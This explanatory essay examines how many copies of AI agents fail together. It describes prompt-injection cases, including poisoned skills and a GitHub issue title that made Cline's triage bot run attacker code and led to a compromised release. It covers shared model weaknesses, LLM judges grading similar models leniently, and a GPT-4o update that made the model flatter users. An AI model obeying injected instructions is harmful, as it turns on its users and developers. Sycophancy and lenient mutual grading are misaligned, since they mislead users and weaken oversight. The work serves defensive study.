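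Attacks hidden in a shared tool can reach users with very different requests. *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) tested poisoned "skills", packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. The same unaltered packages caused harm in all four agent configurations tested. In 60.9% of cases on one benchmark, Claude Code completed both the user's task and the attacker's action in the same run within two tries. A user who got the requested result would have little reason to suspect the skill.

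Changing the harness can stop many attacks. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, replayed 456 successful attack cases in a different harness, keeping the model, task and attack the same. The attack worked again in 102 cases (22.4%). The rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code.

The new harness accounts for only part of this drop, because each case ran only once and some attacks would have failed on a rerun in the original harness too. If half would have worked again there, as half did in the Arena, the new harness cut the success rate by slightly more than half. The experiment also can't show whether the new harnesses broke these particular attacks or were harder to attack in general.

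### One issue title and 4,000 downloads

In February 2026, a single injected input led to unwanted software on many developers' machines. The target was Cline, an open-source AI coding tool whose developers had added a Claude-based bot in December 2025 to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on its GitHub page. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the bot could run commands, so instructions in the title of a report could make it run an attacker's code. That code could tamper with files that Cline's release system later used, and so expose the credentials for publishing new versions. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to the title of one report.

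On February 17, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The damage was small, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and the Cline program itself was unchanged.

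Only one agent, the bot, had to follow the injected instructions. The attack then spread through a package that thousands of people trusted. The event shows how widely an attack can spread from one compromised agent, but not how many of 4,000 agents would have followed the same instructions.

Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* describes a test closer to that situation. Israeli researchers found that some companies' documentation for AI agents included commands to install software packages that did not exist. They registered several of the missing names and uploaded harmless code that sent a signal when it ran. Within an hour the code had run at a Fortune 500 company, and several dozen more signals followed from other systems. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were among the agents that installed it. Nobody can calculate a success rate from those signals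 without knowing how many agents read the instructions.

Attackers are also placing injections in ordinary web pages and shared tools. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google researchers measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint, a security company, found the same injection templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organized tooling. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated coordinated campaign.

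Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers Ox Security's analysis of software components from July to October 2026. Among the components Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% of tool servers and 26% of skills contained prompt injection or similar manipulation. Publishers hosted 67% of the servers themselves, so outsiders could not check the code running on them. A publisher could change such a tool for every connected agent at once.

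### Shared patches, staged release and varied setups

A developer can also protect every copy at once, because changing a hosted model or its standard instructions takes about the same work for 10,000 copies as for one. Nguyen and colleagues tested explicit warnings about injected instructions on a set of tasks and attacks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable. The warnings reduced the attacks' average success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. With the warnings, one model completed 16.9 percentage points fewer of its users' tasks, while another completed 42.4 points more.

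A new model version can have a similar effect. The attacks collected in the Arena succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. Contestants had developed 344 of these attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that explains little of the difference. Even if all 344 succeeded again on that model, about 37% of the other attacks also succeeded on it.

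Blocking only the exact text of a known attack is a much weaker fix, because a patch also has to stop variations the attacker has not written yet. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, but the adapted ones succeeded on 31% to 95%.

A fix also has to be timely and complete. Security researcher Adnan Khan, who describes the flaw in *Clinejection*, reported it privately to Cline on January 1. The company did not act until Khan published it on February 9, then removed the bot within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, the team deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active, and someone used it eight days later. At the average rate of about 500 downloads an hour, withdrawing the altered package within 30 minutes would have limited it to about 250 downloads.

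Staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first. If 100 of 10,000 copies receive it in the first week, a weakness introduced in that version can affect at most 100 copies that week. This helps only if someone finds the weakness before the rollout continues, and an attacker who finds it first has a reason to wait until more copies have the new version. Staged release doesn't protect against weaknesses that the old version shares, and it can prolong exposure to them if a security patch also goes out in stages. None of the competitions or benchmarks described here measured how much staged release would reduce simultaneous failures.

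Using several different setups limits how many copies can fail together. Suppose an operator divides 10,000 copies equally among four setups, and each setup has an independent 0.1% daily chance of failing completely. The expected number of failures is 10 a day, the same as with one setup. But 2,500 copies fail together about once in 250 days, instead of all 10,000 once in 1,000 days. The standard deviation of daily failures falls from 316 to 158. This is worthwhile if the operator can recover from losing a quarter of the copies but not all of them.

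Separate publishing channels helped protect Cline's extensions for two popular code editors. One escaped the attack because the team had replaced its credentials, and the other because its credentials were never exposed. But separate channels also gave the team more credentials to replace, and it missed one.

In real setups, agents rarely fail independently. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how much protection a variety of models provides by estimating the smallest number of attacks that together defeat every model in a group. One attack is enough if the models are identical and always give the same response to the same input, while models with no weakness in common require one each. The search looks for an attack that defeats as many models as possible, removes those models, and repeats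 with the rest. It can miss a smaller set of attacks, so the estimate may be too high.

The tests used requests for harmful content, not agents' actions, and gave the attacker full access to the models. For eight models from five developers, the search needed an average of 5.4 attacks. The average fell to 4.1 after all eight were trained further on text from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after more training on text from Claude Opus 4.6. For six less varied models, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

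The additional training may have weakened each model separately and also made their weaknesses more alike. In a third group, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual resistance fell by only 5.3%. An operator who chooses models from different companies may therefore get less protection than expected if the companies trained them on the same model's output.

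## Backup agents, shared blind spots and the users who are failed repeatedly

Operators often add redundancy to an unreliable agent by rerunning it after a failure, taking a vote over several runs, or having a second agent check its work. These measures work well against failures that vary at random between attempts. They help much less with failures that come from the task or the model itself, because the backup tends to fail too.

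### What retries and votes can remove

Retrying helps on any task with a success probability p above zero, if something detects each failure before it does harm. Voting doesn't require detecting failures, but it favors the answer the agent gives most often. The table assumes that runs are independent and that each gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer.

| Success probability | At least one of 3 runs is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
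|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 97.2% | nearly 100% |
| 0.6 | 93.6% | 64.8% | 84.6% |
| 0.4 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 15.4% |
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 2.8% | nearly 0% |

Voting across runs makes an agent worse at tasks on which it usually fails. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on 70% of tasks and 0.1 on the rest, its average success rate is 66%, and a vote cannot raise that above 70%, however many runs it includes. If the agent's success probability were 0.66 on every task, a large enough vote would almost always be right. Voting helps least when wrong answers agree, because when they differ, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

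*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much averaging repeated answers can reduce error. Fifteen small models made Fermi estimates, which are rough numerical guesses. With the question and the prompt fixed, the errors in separate answers from one model were practically uncorrelated. But for the median model, 76% to 92% of the variance in errors lay between questions, depending on the analysis, and averaging any number of answers could remove only the rest. Adding another model had limited benefit because two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less.

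### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Engineers faced this problem long before language models in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the results. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed why we should expect such programs to fail together even if the teams never communicate.

Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. Once the input is fixed, two separately written programs fail independently, and both fail with probability θ². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

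E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs. This is the formula for pass^2 with failures in place of successes and inputs in place of tasks, so by Jensen's inequality joint failure is more common than (E[θ])² unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose two agents check another agent's work, and each misses 10% of its errors.

| How the misses are spread | Both checkers miss an error | Three checkers all miss it | Second checker misses what the first missed |
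|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of a miss on every error | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| A 50% chance on a fifth of errors, none on the rest | 5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| A tenth of errors always get through | 10% | 10% | 100% |

An operator who tested each checker separately would measure a 10% miss rate in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the operator has to run both checkers on the same known errors and count how many get past both.

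Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the model to an agent that writes software and another that tests it. Let b be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in a given situation, and t the chance that the tester misses it. A flaw then escapes with probability

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive if the tester tends to miss errors in the same situations where the builder makes them. Ghanem proposes dividing the tester's miss rate on the builder's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from another source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, provided the two sets of flaws are about equally hard to spot. If the flaws from the other source are easier to spot, the ratio will be too high even for an independent tester.

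All this assumes that the second agent doesn't see the first one's verdict. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share a weakness, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors. Hiding the first verdict can prevent conformity bias but doesn't remove any shared weakness.

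### Methods that fail on different inputs

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs built by deliberately different methods. If method A fails on an input with probability θ_A and method B with probability θ_B, both fail with probability

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

With a single method, the covariance can't be negative because it is a variance. It can be negative with two methods if one does well where the other does badly, and joint failures are then rarer than if the methods failed independently.

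Suppose half of an agent's errors are in arithmetic and half are in applying company policy. A conventional program misses 2% of the arithmetic errors and 18% of the policy errors, while a language model misses 18% of the arithmetic errors and 2% of the policy errors. Each misses 10% overall. With two separately written programs of the first kind, 1.64% of errors would be missed by both, compared with 0.36% for the program paired with the language model.

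This is an argument for pairing an agent with something other than a second agent. Ghanem lists code analyzers and formal proofs among the options, but notes that they restore independence only for the kinds of flaw they cover. They also check work against a specification, so they can't catch mistakes in the specification.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment and its replication

Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write, separately, a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

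Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They used 23 models in five coding harnesses and asked each combination for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases, and 27 of these 48 made no mistakes on a million new inputs. On 429 of the new inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with an expected 115 if the failures had been independent.

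The published counts suggest a simple pattern in these joint failures, with 18 of the 48 programs failing together on the same 419 inputs and one other pair failing together on the remaining ten. The main cause was a geometric shortcut. The programs had to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' models made this mistake.

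Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. Based on the pattern above, about 157 of the 387 failures came from the shared fault and 230 from faults found in only one program, mostly from a single version that failed on 10,469 inputs. Voting removed almost all of the 230 but reduced the 157 only to 131. In 31% of the groups, at least two of the three programs had the shared fault, so the vote gave the wrong result on all 419 inputs.

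Ron and colleagues regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It is good evidence that a vote protects against one unusually bad program, but voting protects much less against a mistake that more than a third of the programs share. The experiment also covers only one specification, with one program from each combination of model, harness and language.

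### Language models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but one pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

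Such agreement can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The weaker models alone don't explain the vote's lower accuracy, because if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

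On some questions, no choice of models helps. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, although the answer key may have been wrong for some of them.

Language models also grade similar models leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine language models graded other models' answers without an answer key. One Qwen model graded a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. For all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher grades than their accuracy alone would predict.

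In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to find models that fail differently. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed pairs of answers from different models with a standard file compressor. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share many patterns, so the saving indicates how different the texts are. Tieman and Markou subtracted the part of this difference that remained after they shuffled the characters, and used the rest to measure how differently two models write.

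This measure predicted errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Tieman and Markou scored how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average score fell 48%, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers predicted almost nothing when they grouped pairs in the same way.

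The measure could help an operator choose a backup model, but the relationship is weak (rank correlation −0.22 with capability and meaning held fixed). The researchers have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable. Their chance level accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for differences in question difficulty, so part of the remaining 0.086 could be the Eckhardt–Lee effect, which can occur even when models share no quirks.

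### Whether more capable models fail more alike

Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for the models' design and which company made them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, report a similar result for trading decisions. Seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that followed from the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then correlated the remainder across models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. It averaged about one half across all seven models, so averaging the decisions of even an unlimited number of such models would leave about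 half the variance of a single model's decision. However, the 21 pairs come from only seven models, and the remainder includes sensible responses to the same news and price trends.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports a contrary result from testing 12 models on commonsense questions with misleading cues. The five most similar pairs all came from a cluster of weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs.

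How much of the trend is real depends on what counts as chance agreement. Two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A common score therefore measures only the excess:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the middle row of the checker table, both checkers are right on 85% of errors and both are wrong on 5%, so they agree on 90% and score 0.44. The checkers share no quirks, and the whole score comes from a fifth of the errors being hard. Goel and colleagues use a more refined measure that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' stated probabilities, but its chance level also treats all questions as equally hard. They argue that difficulty matters little, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

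Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reached a different conclusion when they accounted for each question's difficulty in estimating how often models would agree by chance. On the two collections of results that Kim and colleagues had used, the agreement beyond chance mostly shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models, agreement fell slightly below chance.

But difficulty can also hide real similarity. We can estimate how hard a question is for language models only by seeing how many of them get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. Jo and colleagues found no excess agreement when they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the larger collection, which includes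 many openly available models, the models still clustered by developer and model family, so some shared errors seem to come from shared origins.

Faulty answer keys could also contribute to the trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer, and their agreement will count as a shared mistake. The evidence supports a trend toward more similar errors on standard tests, but it doesn't show how much of the trend comes from the models and how much from the questions that good models still get wrong.

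An operator who only wants to know whether a second model will catch the first one's errors can ignore this dispute, because the joint failure rate is the same whatever its cause. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If the models share a quirk, a model from another family may help. If the task itself is hard or ambiguous, a clearer request or a different kind of check is a better choice.

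### The same average failure rate, for different people

Shared failures also affect how harm is distributed among users. Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent ten tasks a month, and 5% of runs fail. If every run carries the same risk, about 400 people see at least one failure and only about one person sees more than three. If the agent always fails the same 5% of people, perhaps because of their language or the format of their records, 50 people see ten failures each and everyone else sees none. Both cases produce about 500 failures a month, so telling them apart requires records that link runs to users.

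Those 50 people could switch to another company's agent. If its failures were unrelated to the first agent's, two or three of them would still have the problem, but if it had the same blind spot, all 50 would.

Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2022 called outcome homogenization. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Kim and colleagues report on a simulated job market in which 20 firms used various language models to rank real résumés, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With unrelated rankings the share would be 0.3% (0.75^20), so the ratio is roughly 60. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have got no interview. As Kim and colleagues point out, some of these résumés may have been poor fits for the job, so the ratio doesn't measure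 how many people the models rejected wrongly.

### Why firms might choose the same model anyway

In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan gave the name "algorithmic monoculture" to the problem of many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. They showed that each firm can gain by adopting a shared algorithm even when the firms lose as a group.

In a small example, two firms each hire one person, in random order, from three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's own reviewers rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A commercial algorithm is more accurate, with 70%, 15% and 15%, but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

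| | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. The chance that either of them hires the outstanding candidate is then 85%, compared with 88% if both had kept their own reviewers. When the algorithm ranks that candidate last, both firms make the same mistake.

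### Training several models from the same data

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. They compare these with models each trained on separate data, whose errors on that person are independent. The answer depends on the source of the errors, much as it does for retries.

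If errors come from random choices during training, retraining on the same data with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for "replicable" training methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples of data when the random choices are the same. Their errors depend mainly on those choices, so the chance that k models trained with new random choices all fail a given person shrinks exponentially with k.

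If errors come from gaps in the data, only more data helps. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on that sample may then fail the same people. Reducing this chance to 1% takes a sample of about 460 people. The theorems cover yes-or-no classification, which is much simpler than an agent's work, but they explain why vendors that train on the same public text may all serve a rare group badly.

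### One update that reached every user

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company completed the release on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said that its automated tests had looked good and that a small group of users who tried the new version liked it, although some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off.

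A trial with a few users is a form of staged release, and here it did not stop the update. People often like flattery, so users' approval was a poor test for this fault, and a larger trial would have given the same misleading result with more precision.

The update changed the model for everyone, but the harm probably varied widely. A person asking for a recipe lost little, while someone seeking approval for a dangerous decision could lose much more. The reversal also reached everyone within days of the release.

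### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objections to monoculture are weaker than they look. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get a job however many algorithms the firms use. If the firms share a ranking, a candidate who comes second at one firm can come first at the next, because the top candidate has already been hired.

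Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of this argument. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they preferred, because the firms competed for the same people. Applying widely also helped less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when firms used one model, compared with about seven times as likely when they ranked applicants at random.

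The argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to most uses of agents, because an agent's failure to understand one customer's request doesn't let another customer succeed instead. Hedden and Raghavan accept that variety helps more people when each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, because the number of jobs can then grow. Users of agents are closer to that case, since the number of successes isn't fixed either.

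They also point out that bias is easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm than when it depends on many algorithms and the order in which firms hire. This argument does carry over to agents. Many people can report a fault in a widely used agent, and one company can correct it. If a dozen agents each have a different fault, each fault needs its own investigation and produces fewer complaints.

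A shared model may also be better than the alternatives. In the job-market simulations, firms hired the strongest applicants most often when they all used the latest models, even though those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the 11 programs written with OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial tests all ran on a million inputs without a mistake. Choosing any of them would have been safer than a vote among three programs picked at random.

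Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining several algorithms into one that everyone uses. In theory this can do at least as well as having each firm use a different algorithm, though they doubt whether it is practical.

Whether variety is better for users depends on whether they can recognize a failure and try another model. Suppose a shared model always fails 2% of people, while three weaker models each fail 10%. Someone who uses only one model is better off with the shared one. If the weaker models' failures are unrelated, all three fail only 0.1% of people, so variety is better for those who can try each in turn. But if the failures overlap as much as in the middle row of the checker table, all three fail 2.5% of people, and the shared model is better even for those who try all three.
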